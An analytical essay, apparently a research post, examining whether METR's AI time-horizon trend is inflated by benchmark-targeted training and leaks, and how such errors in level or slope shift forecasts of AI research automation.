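This is weak evidence against a growing gap, because there was no reason to expect the new suite to reset it. METR kept 155 of the old tasks, and all 73 additions came from HCAST, whose topics were already public. A developer that had trained on those topics would have had much the same advantage on both suites. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

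The new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 could provide a better test if METR ran the same models on both the old and new suites. Models from before targeted training became common could help separate the effect of harder tasks from that of unfamiliar ones. If those models' time horizons fall by half a doubling on the new suite and the newest model's falls by two, the other 1.5 doublings are an estimate of the newest model's gap. But old models fail nearly every task on a suite of very long tasks, and the strongest models are beyond the old suite's reliable range, so few models may have usable horizons on both.

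The measured slope also depends on how evaluators join results from different suites. Suppose the gap grows by one doubling a year and an unfamiliar suite replaces the old one after two years. The newest model's measured horizon would drop to a quarter of its value on the old suite. An evaluator who assumes the new tasks are simply harder might rescale the results so that models tested on both suites match. This would keep the two false doublings, and the next two years would add two more. Without rescaling, the line would be too steep within each suite and drop at each replacement, but its average slope over many replacements would be about right.

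### Comparing with other benchmarks

Another easy test is to check whether horizons on METR's suite grow faster than scores on other benchmarks. Similar growth would be weak evidence against a growing gap, since developers can target the other benchmarks too. Ho and colleagues' combined scale can reveal uneven targeting. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its general score predicted. But on that scale, targeting that raised every benchmark would look like a gain in general ability.

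Disagreement between trends is more informative, though it can have causes other than training towards benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizons of models released in 2024 doubled every 143 days on their own tasks and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Because SWE-bench's tasks come from public code, training may have inflated scores on it by a growing amount. The benchmark's time estimates could also explain the difference. They assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and Kwa and colleagues suspected that they are especially low for easier tasks. That would make early models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

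The best comparison is with a benchmark that developers have had little reason to target. Epoch AI considered WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Epoch AI found no acceleration, but had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect most breaks in the trend.

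### Other things that change with each generation

New models usually arrive with new agent software, the program around a model that supplies its tools, manages its memory and decides when it should retry. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, argue that the effects of the two can't be separated in METR's data or SWE-bench's. On METR's hardest tasks, they found only one model from after September 2024 that ran on the same agent software as earlier models. They turned to a competitive programming benchmark that uses no agent software, which avoids the problem but leaves out the long agent tasks that the time horizon is about.

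METR's move to a new evaluation platform in January gives an idea of the size of the effect. On the old tasks, the change shortened GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 (0.6 doublings) and lengthened Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164 (0.4 doublings). Some of this is random variation between runs, since only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different scores, but the shifts are about as large as the 0.5-doubling error in the power calculation.

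Software that helps equally on both suites does not change the gap between them. But developers often tune their software on public benchmarks, which could widen the gap even if the model had no targeted training. Evaluators can use the same software for every model and both suites, though a new model may then do worse than it would with the tools it trained on.

Using rankings wouldn't avoid this problem. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used results on a subset of tasks to predict agents' full scores on eight benchmarks. When agents ran on unfamiliar software, the predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90%, but ranked the agents nearly as accurately. Calculating the gap requires the horizons themselves, not just their order.

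Computing per task has also grown. In Ndzomga's data, one SWE-bench Verified task cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model. Extra computing helps most when an agent can check its work and try again. If the targeted tasks give clearer feedback than the untargeted ones, bigger budgets will widen the gap for reasons unrelated to training. Setting the same spending limit for every model would control for this, and testing at several limits would show whether the gap depends on the budget.

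Epoch AI notes that greater use of computing power at run time, heavier reinforcement learning and reasoning before answering all arrived within a few months of each other. A break in the trend around that time can't be attributed to any one of them. The two-suite comparison handles this better, because any change that helps equally on both suites cancels out.

One problem that would hide a growing gap is the targeted suite's upper limit, which is about 16 hours for METR's January tasks. In the three-generation example, the third model is already at that limit. A fourth would exceed it, so the gap would appear to stop growing or even shrink.

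Leaks have a similar effect. Running a closed model on private tasks means sending those tasks to the developer's servers, and a developer may also happen to train on the same topics. The supposedly untargeted suite then gets easier for newer models, and the measured gap narrows even though their horizons on unfamiliar work haven't changed. Evaluators can check for this by writing a small batch of new tasks for each model generation and comparing the newest model's results on the new tasks and the older private ones.

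## What the measurements so far show

No study published so far has run the full test, which would measure several generations of models on both a targeted and an untargeted suite. Most were done for other purposes, such as checking METR's statistics, but their results still answer some narrower questions, including whether leaked tasks have inflated METR's horizons and whether errors in the human completion times could change the growth rate.

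### Public and private tasks

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, argues, among other criticisms of METR's time horizon, that benchmark tasks leak into training data and that METR's tasks are unlike real work.

In March 2026 METR counted 34 tasks with public prompts and solutions among the 228 in its enlarged suite, or about 15%. These were one of the 66 shortest tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench problems. Their public listings ask developers not to train on them. METR then recalculated each model's horizon using only the 194 private tasks.

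Removing the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10% for most models, and some models did better without them. That is only 0.07 to 0.15 doublings, far less than the uncertainty in any single horizon. The effect on the public tasks themselves could be somewhat larger, since they are a small part of the suite. If they had the same mix of lengths as the private ones, and β were 0.86 as in the earlier examples, a horizon 5 to 10% too long would correspond to a gain of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 in log-odds on the public tasks, which would raise a 50% success rate to between 57% and 65%. So most models may have had some help from public material, but they can't have memorised the answers wholesale.

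Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a drop of 40%, or 0.74 doublings. METR traced the drop by comparing the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, on the public tasks that the older model didn't always pass:

| Public task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST: local research question | 0% | 0% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
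| RE-Bench: reinforcement learning for a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: running a model on Rust coding contests | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: fixing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

On all the tasks, the horizon rose by about 1.3 doublings between the two models, from roughly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for the other. On the private tasks, it rose by only about half a doubling, assuming Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on those tasks is also near five hours. Four RE-Bench problems account for almost all of this difference. They affect the horizon this much because the suite has few tasks that long.

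When METR asked Anthropic about this, the company said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR's simple checks also found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. The RE-Bench problems are mostly about optimisation, where the agent tries to maximise a number such as speed or accuracy. The model also did very well on the optimisation tasks in Anthropic's model card. METR concluded that the high scores were probably legitimate, and that the drop shows how far a few tasks can move a horizon.

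Anthropic's answer rules out training on the public tasks, but not practice on other optimisation problems. Such problems are convenient for training because the grader only has to read a number. This practice would raise scores on RE-Bench and on Anthropic's own optimisation tasks even if no test tasks had leaked, and some of the gain would be real skill.

One inflated horizon has little effect on the estimated growth rate. Suppose a dozen record-setting models come out at even intervals over 25 months while horizons double every 89 days, and the last model's horizon is 0.74 doublings too long. A line fitted to all twelve gives a doubling time of 86 days. Leaks would seriously distort the slope only if they generally inflated the horizons of newer models much more than those of older ones, and only one model stands out in METR's 50% horizons.

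The 80% horizons changed more when METR left out the public tasks, and most of the recent models' horizons got shorter. A growing gap would produce this pattern, but the public tasks may simply be easy for recent models.

An earlier check of the original suite, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, May 2025), refitted the trend on the HCAST tasks that METR's data marked as fully private. GPT-2, GPT-3 and a version of GPT-3.5 had to be dropped because none of them had passed a fully private task, which left their horizons undefined. Without them, the trend starts with GPT-4 and covers only about two years. abstractapplic also distrusted some of the time estimates, since the dataset put the easy version of abstractapplic's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

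Thomas Kwa, the METR paper's lead author, replied in the comments that adding the shortest tasks and RE-Bench to the private HCAST tasks, which keeps the early models in the analysis, gives a doubling time of about eight months, with wide error bars. He said METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive to make from scratch.

A doubling time of eight months is slightly longer than the published 207 days, or 6.8 months. The slopes differ by about 0.02 doublings a month, so if leaks caused the whole difference, they would have widened the gap between the two trends by only a quarter of a doubling a year. The error bars are so wide that the difference could easily be chance. Kwa's version also includes the RE-Bench problems, which METR later counted as public. These can't have mattered much for the older models, which mostly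 failed long tasks, but they mattered a great deal for Claude Opus 4.6.

All these comparisons test for leaks, the narrowest form of targeted training. METR's private tasks cover the same topics as its public ones, so a developer who practised on those topics, a possibility *How to game the METR plot* describes, would do better on both.

### Growth rates on different tasks

Growth rates on different sets of tasks bear more directly on the slope. Kwa and colleagues found the largest recorded difference, with a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on METR's own task suite. That is a difference of about 2.7 doublings a year. If targeted training caused all of it, SWE-bench Verified's exaggeration of capability relative to METR's suite would have grown about sixfold in one year.

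Kwa and colleagues suspected that the annotators' time estimates for SWE-bench Verified were too low for easy tasks, which could explain much of the difference. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the annotators put easy tasks at a third of the time METR's contractors would take but judged the hard ones correctly. As models progressed from easy tasks to hard ones, their horizons would gain an extra 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). If that happened within a year, it would explain more than half of the difference.

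The rest could be targeted training, leaks of public code, or noise from fitting a trend to one year of models, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. But the comparison does show that a growth rate can be off by a factor of two on a benchmark that developers watch closely.

Changing the mix of tasks can noticeably change the measured growth rate. METR describes its trend as somewhat sensitive to task composition. The January suite kept nearly all the old tasks, yet the growth rate for models since 2023 was 0.6 doublings a year higher on it than on the previous suite. A difference of that size between a targeted and an untargeted suite would therefore be weak evidence of a growing gap.

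The best evidence against a growing gap in the early period comes from Kwa and colleagues, who compared messy and clean tasks. Success rates rose by 40 percentage points on both kinds of task up to May 2025. Training environments are mostly clean, so if models had been learning habits that work only on clean tasks, success rates on those tasks should have risen more.

Equal gains in percentage points can reflect different gains in ability, and correcting for this would strengthen the result. A rise from 10% to 50% is a gain of 2.2 in log-odds, compared with 1.7 for a rise from 30% to 70%. Models started out worse on messy tasks, so a 40-point rise on those tasks probably took at least as much improvement as the same rise on clean ones.

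The comparison ends in May 2025, though, when spending on environments was still small compared with what followed, and its messy tasks were still on familiar topics. Naam's later figures from inside OpenAI point the other way, but they measure real work, which differs from the benchmark in much more than familiarity.

Defenders of METR's trend often answer such doubts by pointing out that many benchmarks, measured in different ways, show similar growth. Witkin replied to readers that many of the other time horizons also rest on annotators' guesses, that the tasks are just as unrealistic, and that the leading laboratories are aggressively fine-tuning their models for all of these benchmarks. If so, the benchmarks' errors are correlated, and their agreement is weak evidence for the trend.

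Witkin's reply contains no direct evidence about what the laboratories train on, but the argument about correlated errors holds even if Witkin is only partly right about that. The argument also fits Epoch AI's results, since the three measures that showed an acceleration draw heavily on programming and mathematics.

### Gains on harder tasks

Targeted training might also affect which tasks improve. Developers move to harder practice tasks as their models improve, so models might gain more on hard tasks than expected from their general progress.

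METR's data seem to show exactly that, with the fastest gains moving to longer and longer tasks. But Meng and colleagues found in August 2026 that most of this shift would appear even if models improved equally at everything. They used the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of success are a model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Take an easy task of difficulty −1, a hard task of difficulty 2, and four models whose ability rises one unit at a time:

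| Model's ability | Success on the easy task | Success on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 12% |
| 1 | 88% | 27% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 73% |

As ability rises from 0 to 1, both tasks gain 15 points. From 2 to 3, the hard task gains 23 points and the easy task gains 3, because the easy task has little room left to improve. Meng and colleagues grouped METR's original tasks by how long people take to do them, and found that a single rising ability reproduced most of the observed pattern.

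To look for anything left over, they used LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark they chose because it needs no agent software. They collected results for 66 models on 1,055 problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only. Holding that estimate fixed, they checked whether models released after September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning model came out, did better on the hard problems than it predicted.

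Meng and colleagues' most cautious estimate of the effect is about 0.40 in log-odds, enough to raise the success rate on hard problems from roughly 18% to 25%. They couldn't estimate from the data how sharply hard problems separate strong models from weak ones, because the fit was unstable and the effect sometimes changed sign, so they set that sharpness by hand and tried different values. Most of the effect comes from the strongest reasoning models, and it grew over the study period instead of appearing all at once.

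Meng and colleagues call a general rise in ability a change of "level", and a gain concentrated on hard tasks a change of "shape". Their "level" describes a single model, so a steady rise in it from one release to the next appears as a slope in METR's trend line. Their conclusion that progress is mostly a matter of level is therefore not evidence for a one-time boost.

The extra 0.40 could come from targeted training, but it could equally come from letting models reason at length, which helps most on hard problems. It could also come from leaks, since a memorised answer helps most on a problem the model couldn't otherwise solve. The study relies on contest dates to guard against leaks, because a model that finished training before a contest can't have trained on its problems. The dates don't rule out training on the many older contest problems, which come with ready-made tests and suit reinforcement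 learning very well.

Meng and colleagues limit their claim to competitive programming, where hard problems need only short reasoning. They didn't measure time horizons on LiveCodeBench, so their result doesn't determine the level or slope of METR's trend line. It does remove one possible argument that labs target benchmarks, because ordinary progress also shifts gains towards longer tasks.

### Errors in the human times

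Every horizon depends on how long people took to do the tasks, and METR treats those times as exact. Its method leaves out failed human attempts, ignores the uncertainty of an average taken over one or two people, and uses rough estimates for tasks where nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler reworked the analysis in November 2026 to see how much this matters, including these uncertainties in the horizons and the doubling times.

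The time horizon estimates turned out to be fragile. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%. Counting failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%, or 0.4 to 0.6 doublings, since people who give up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. An error as large as the typical difference between two people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. Such errors would change the doubling time by less than 10%, which would put METR's 89 days between about 80 and 98, so they can't explain the drop from 207 days.

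ErnestScribbler suggested that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change the growth rate and can't be tested with METR's public data. If those people worked twice as fast as the ones who timed the short tasks, the long tasks would look half as long as they should, and the newest models' horizons would be one doubling too short. At 89 days per doubling, horizons grow by 8.2 doublings in two years. Adding the missing doubling would make that 9.2 and shorten the doubling time to 79 days. This bias would hide growth, so it would partly offset a widening targeting gap.

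In its March note, METR found an error that works in the other direction. It estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because the data are this noisy, METR overestimated the lengths of most of the tasks with the longest recorded times, so models strong enough to pass them appear able to complete longer tasks than they actually can.

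To estimate the size of the effect, METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset without noise. With this correction, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours, and 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks only. The method is very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A cruder correction, capping every task at eight hours, shortened recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

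The noise correction hardly affected models released before Claude Opus 4.5. An error that lengthens only the newest horizons steepens the end of the trend line, as would a gap that has just started to grow, so any comparison of the last two or three points with the older trend has to allow for it. The error has little effect on a doubling time fitted to a dozen models, for the same reason that one inflated horizon has little effect, so it doesn't conflict with ErnestScribbler's finding.

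### METR's harder tasks

The suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 is the closest so far to a fresh test, because its new tasks are longer and harder than the ones developers had known about for years. They still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

The 3.6-month doubling time on the new tasks puts some limit on how fast the gap can have been growing. It equals 3.3 doublings a year, against 4.1 for the 89-day figure from January. If the new tasks were unfamiliar to every model and the gap on the January suite had been growing by two doublings a year, horizons on the new tasks would have grown by only about 2.1 doublings a year, a doubling time of 5.7 months. The actual difference between the two rates is 0.8 doublings a year, not much more than the difference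 METR got in January by changing only the mix of tasks.

The limit is loose because the two rates cover different periods, and real progress may have sped up in between and masked some growth in the gap. The tasks are also still mainly software problems with checkable answers. If a model has trained on many optimisation problems, a new one will be of a familiar type, even if nobody outside METR has seen it.

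Models did badly on METR's two tests of judgement, which involved designing evaluations and grading philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by this and welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

Learning anything about the slope from these tests would require scores for several generations of models. METR reports that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so at least some recent progress extends beyond what a program can check.

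### Faster research as the rival explanation

The trend line may have become steeper because real progress sped up. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed attempt to find out whether AI systems now speed up the research that produces their successors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to the end of October. The team conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

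The published estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

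AECI is made of benchmark scores, so a widening targeting gap would raise it just as real progress would. METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the recent speedup implies a limit on this effect. If growth is 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, everything else together adds only about 0.18 of the old rate, and growth in the gap since October 2025 would have to fit within that. But the old rate is itself a benchmark trend from the years when reinforcement learning was scaling up. If the gap was already growing then, the comparison doesn't account for that earlier inflation. AI systems may also have sped up the building of training environments, which would widen the gap at the same time as research got faster.

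When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration shrank to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The second possibility shows how a difference in level can look like a difference in slope. Suppose other developers' models score three points higher than Anthropic's models of equal ability, and Anthropic overtakes them during a year in which its scores rise by 20 points. The line through the leading models rises by only 17 points, because it starts at a score that includes the three points from tuning and ends at one that doesn't. If that is what happened, 1.4 is too low, even though the three-point gap stayed the same throughout the year.

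Analysts also disagree about whether Anthropic's trend became steeper or made a one-time jump. Mowshowitz accepts that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the rate otherwise unchanged. The scores of unreleased internal models make that hard to maintain, and including the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times steeper afterwards also fit the data well. On that reading, some of the faster growth METR measured was a one-time rise in level, but most of the acceleration remains.

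nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, after METR's report appeared. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the growth rate of the best models roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their growth rate roughly doubled about a year later, in late 2025. Nobody had credited OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were too weak to help much in 2024. nostalgebraist therefore asked why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving later.

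If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's steeper line comes from the kind of training most likely to open a targeting gap, and METR has attributed the effect of a training method to AI researchers. The timing is a problem for this view, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had one of the longest horizons of any model in February 2025, which suggests that Anthropic was training heavily on agent tasks well before its trend changed. METR also saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and on the compute spent in each area of training, so it could have noticed a late scale-up. METR did think that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

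In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive researchers would have to be for METR's explanation to hold, without having seen the unredacted report. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Improving algorithms takes computing for experiments as well as research labour, and if the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for some uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra estimates that researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times after several months of using up the easier ideas.

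Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But informal reports are weak evidence, and the calculation is sensitive to the speed-up they give. If researchers were only four times as productive, algorithms would improve twice as fast, and on Cotra's assumptions overall progress would be 1.5 to 1.7 times its old rate, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Something else would have to explain the rest of the 1.9-times acceleration, and a widening gap between benchmark scores and ability is one candidate.

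Most of the evidence that could decide between these explanations is secret. According to METR, Anthropic redacted it to protect confidential information that could help competitors. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's published list of what it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress might be especially useful, because a company can measure how much computing a new method saves without relying on agent benchmarks.

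METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. It also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which would tend to hide growth, and that the link between these scores and broader real-world ability is uncertain. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Readers outside the company can check only that the scores rose faster, and have to take the attribution to AI largely on METR's word.

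## What each case implies for forecasts of agent autonomy

In an appendix to METR's original time horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues calculated how errors in level and slope affect a forecast of when a model will reach a one-month horizon. They chose a month, which they set at 167 working hours, partly because new employees often start producing value around then. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and they assumed a doubling time of 218 days. Reaching 167 hours would therefore take eight doublings, or 4.8 years.

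If o1's true horizon was half as long as measured, the forecast needs one more doubling, which delays the date by 218 days, or 0.6 years. If the true doubling time is twice the estimated 218 days, each of the eight doublings takes an extra 218 days, which delays the date by 4.8 years.

For a model with horizon H, a doubling time D and a target horizon H*, the rule is

$$\text{wait} = D \cdot \log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H}\right)$$

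A constant targeting gap of B doublings delays every target by B × D, where D is the doubling time, whether the target is a month of work or a year. If the true doubling time is r times the measured one, the wait is also r times as long, so the delay grows with the distance to the target.

Kwa and colleagues concluded that long-range forecasts are much more sensitive to the slope than to the level. That was clearly right when the one-month target was eight doublings away, because a level error would have had to reach a factor of 256 to shift the forecast date as much as a twofold error in the doubling time. But the target is now only about 2.6 doublings above METR's latest figure, so a level error of about sixfold would shift the date as much.

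### Dates from the latest figures

Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months. The table applies the rule to those figures under four assumptions. The correction sizes are invented for illustration and aren't estimates of the real gap. The 2,000-hour target is roughly a working year.

| Assumption | Horizon now | Doubling time (months) | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
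|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measured figures are right | 27 h | 3.6 | 9.5 | 22.4 |
| The horizon is too long by a constant factor of 2 | 13.5 h | 3.6 | 13.1 | 26.0 |
| A growing gap made up a quarter of the last 24 months' growth | 8.5 h | 4.8 | 20.6 | 37.8 |
| The horizon is right, but growth returns to the 2019–2025 pace | 27 h | 6.8 | 17.9 | 42.2 |

Extrapolating the measured figures from November 2026 gives a one-month horizon in September 2027 and a one-year horizon in October 2028. Applying the constant factor makes both dates 3.6 months later, as the derivation for a one-time boost implies.

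At 3.6 months per doubling, the measured horizon doubled 6.7 times in 24 months. If the gap grew from zero over that period and supplied a quarter of those doublings, it is now 1.7 doublings, or a factor of 3.2, so the underlying horizon is 8.5 hours. The underlying horizon doubled the other five times, or once every 4.8 months.

The one-month target then arrives about 11 months later than a forecast based on the measured figures, and the one-year target about 15 months later. Eight months of each delay come from the gap that has already opened. The slower pace ahead adds three months for the one-month target and more than seven for the one-year target. So even a growing gap acts mostly like a level error for near targets.

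Let s be the share of measured growth that came from the gap, m the number of measured doublings while the gap was growing, and n the number still to go on the measured line. Then

$$\text{wait} = D_{\text{measured}} \cdot \frac{n + s\,m}{1 - s}$$

The wait for both targets rises steeply with s, the share of growth that the gap supplied. If s is 10%, the targets are 13 and 28 months away. If s is 50%, they are 43 and 69 months away, and today's best model has an underlying horizon of 2.7 hours.

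The table's last row describes agents with no targeting gap. They really improved, but the gains from the training that improved them have now run out. That slowdown would delay the one-year target more than the growing gap does, so a late date is still possible even if a forecaster rules out targeting.

The 27-hour figure also comes from METR's newest tasks. If developers hadn't yet trained on similar tasks, the gap on the new ones may be smaller than the table assumes, regardless of what happened on the older suite.

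For distant targets, errors in the human completion times matter less than any of this. If those times were systematically off by a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler considered, each date would shift 4.3 months earlier or later. A 10% change in the doubling time would shift the one-month date by about a month and the one-year date by about two months.

Requiring higher reliability also shortens horizons by a roughly constant factor. In Kwa and colleagues' data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and grew at about the same rate. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents reach a given horizon at 80% reliability seven to nine months after they reach it at 50%. METR noted in January that some work needs success rates of 98% or more to be worth automating, because failures are costly or hard to spot, and that existing benchmarks cannot measure horizons at such rates.

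### Choosing a horizon to forecast

The measured line is the right one for predicting benchmark results. As long as developers keep adding environments at the same pace, new models' results will fall on that line, and correcting for the gap between benchmark tasks and unfamiliar work would make the prediction worse. In the growing-gap case, METR's plot would show a horizon of about 272 hours in November 2027, while the same model's horizon on unfamiliar work would be about 48 hours.

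For agents doing work they weren't trained for, 48 hours is the relevant figure. Much real work falls somewhere between that and the training tasks. A company that converts data files all day will probably get close to the measured horizon from its agents, because its work resembles the training tasks, but a company with an odd in-house system and no tests may not.

Forecasts that seem to contradict each other often concern different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on fairly difficult software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. The same post puts the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit under 30%. Someone who took the first forecast as a measure of general autonomy would expect a much higher probability.

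Naam extrapolated METR's trend to 1 September 2026 and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal research work is 133 times shorter, about 12 minutes. Reaching a one-month horizon from 12 minutes would take 9.7 doublings, or nearly three years at METR's pace and longer at the slower pace Naam found. OpenAI's internal work differs too much from METR's tasks for these numbers to measure the underlying horizon, but they are more useful than either trend line to an OpenAI manager deciding what to delegate.

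Very long horizons are also hard to interpret, because METR's tasks are self-contained while most months-long projects involve other people. In January, METR noted that its suite has no tasks that would show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or entirely alone. The 2,000-hour column therefore describes the trend line more than any particular job.

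### How forecasters use the trend

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the 2019–2025 trend and forecast a one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. When they used only the models from 2024 and 2025, about half the probability fell in late 2026 or 2027. They had little confidence in this faster forecast because it relied on seven models, but today's measured figures give a similar date, September 2027. They also said the 80% interval left out their largest uncertainties, which were future changes in the trend and how far benchmark results carry over to real work.

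The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, built the time horizon trend into a much larger model that forecasts when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group calls this milestone Automated Coder. In the model, the trend determines how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) the milestone requires.

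The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One of the four reasons was a cut in the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In a simple extrapolation, that cut shortens any wait by a little over a fifth, so it would bring a date in late 2029 forward by about ten months. If part of the faster growth came from a widening gap between benchmark scores and real capability, the same share of those ten months was a mistake.

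The "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder to achieve than the previous one, matters even more. According to METR's Thomas Kwa, changing it can move the date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. As a simplified example, suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. The one-month horizon then arrives in 8.7 months and the one-year horizon in 17, compared with 9.5 and 22 if every doubling took 3.6 months. Infinitely many doublings fit within 36 months, after which the horizon is infinite. If each doubling instead takes 10% *more* time than the last, the one-year horizon takes 29 months and the horizon never becomes infinite.

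Nobody can estimate this parameter well from a few years of data, and training towards benchmarks makes it harder. If the gap between benchmark scores and real capability widens at an accelerating rate, the measured trend bends upwards, just as it would if successive doublings got easier.

By August the group had looked for alternatives to the horizon as an anchor. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) distrusted it because it's unclear which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to Automated Coder, and because people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

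In their simple version, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the uplift that corresponds to Automated Coder at 20x, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone falls in May 2028. The formula is the same as for time horizons, and the same distinction between level and slope applies.

Anthropic's staff surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Lifland and colleagues thought employees probably overestimate their own speed-up, but argued that a bias affects the growth rate only if it increases over time. The same argument applies to METR's slope if the targeting gap is constant. It does not rule out a bias that increases, for example because enthusiasm for AI grows within the company as the tools improve.

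Anchoring the model by time horizon, uplift or revenue gave similar dates for Automated Coder, but the forecasters' own medians differed by more than two years. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070.

### The November update

Three months later the group moved its forecasts much earlier, mainly for reasons other than the time horizon trend. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) started from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the group took to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

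All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their methods give dates more than a year apart. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the staff's reported uplift gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May makes the dates later, because it implies slower growth between May and November than in most of those histories. Both versions have the same level today, so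 the difference comes entirely from the slope.

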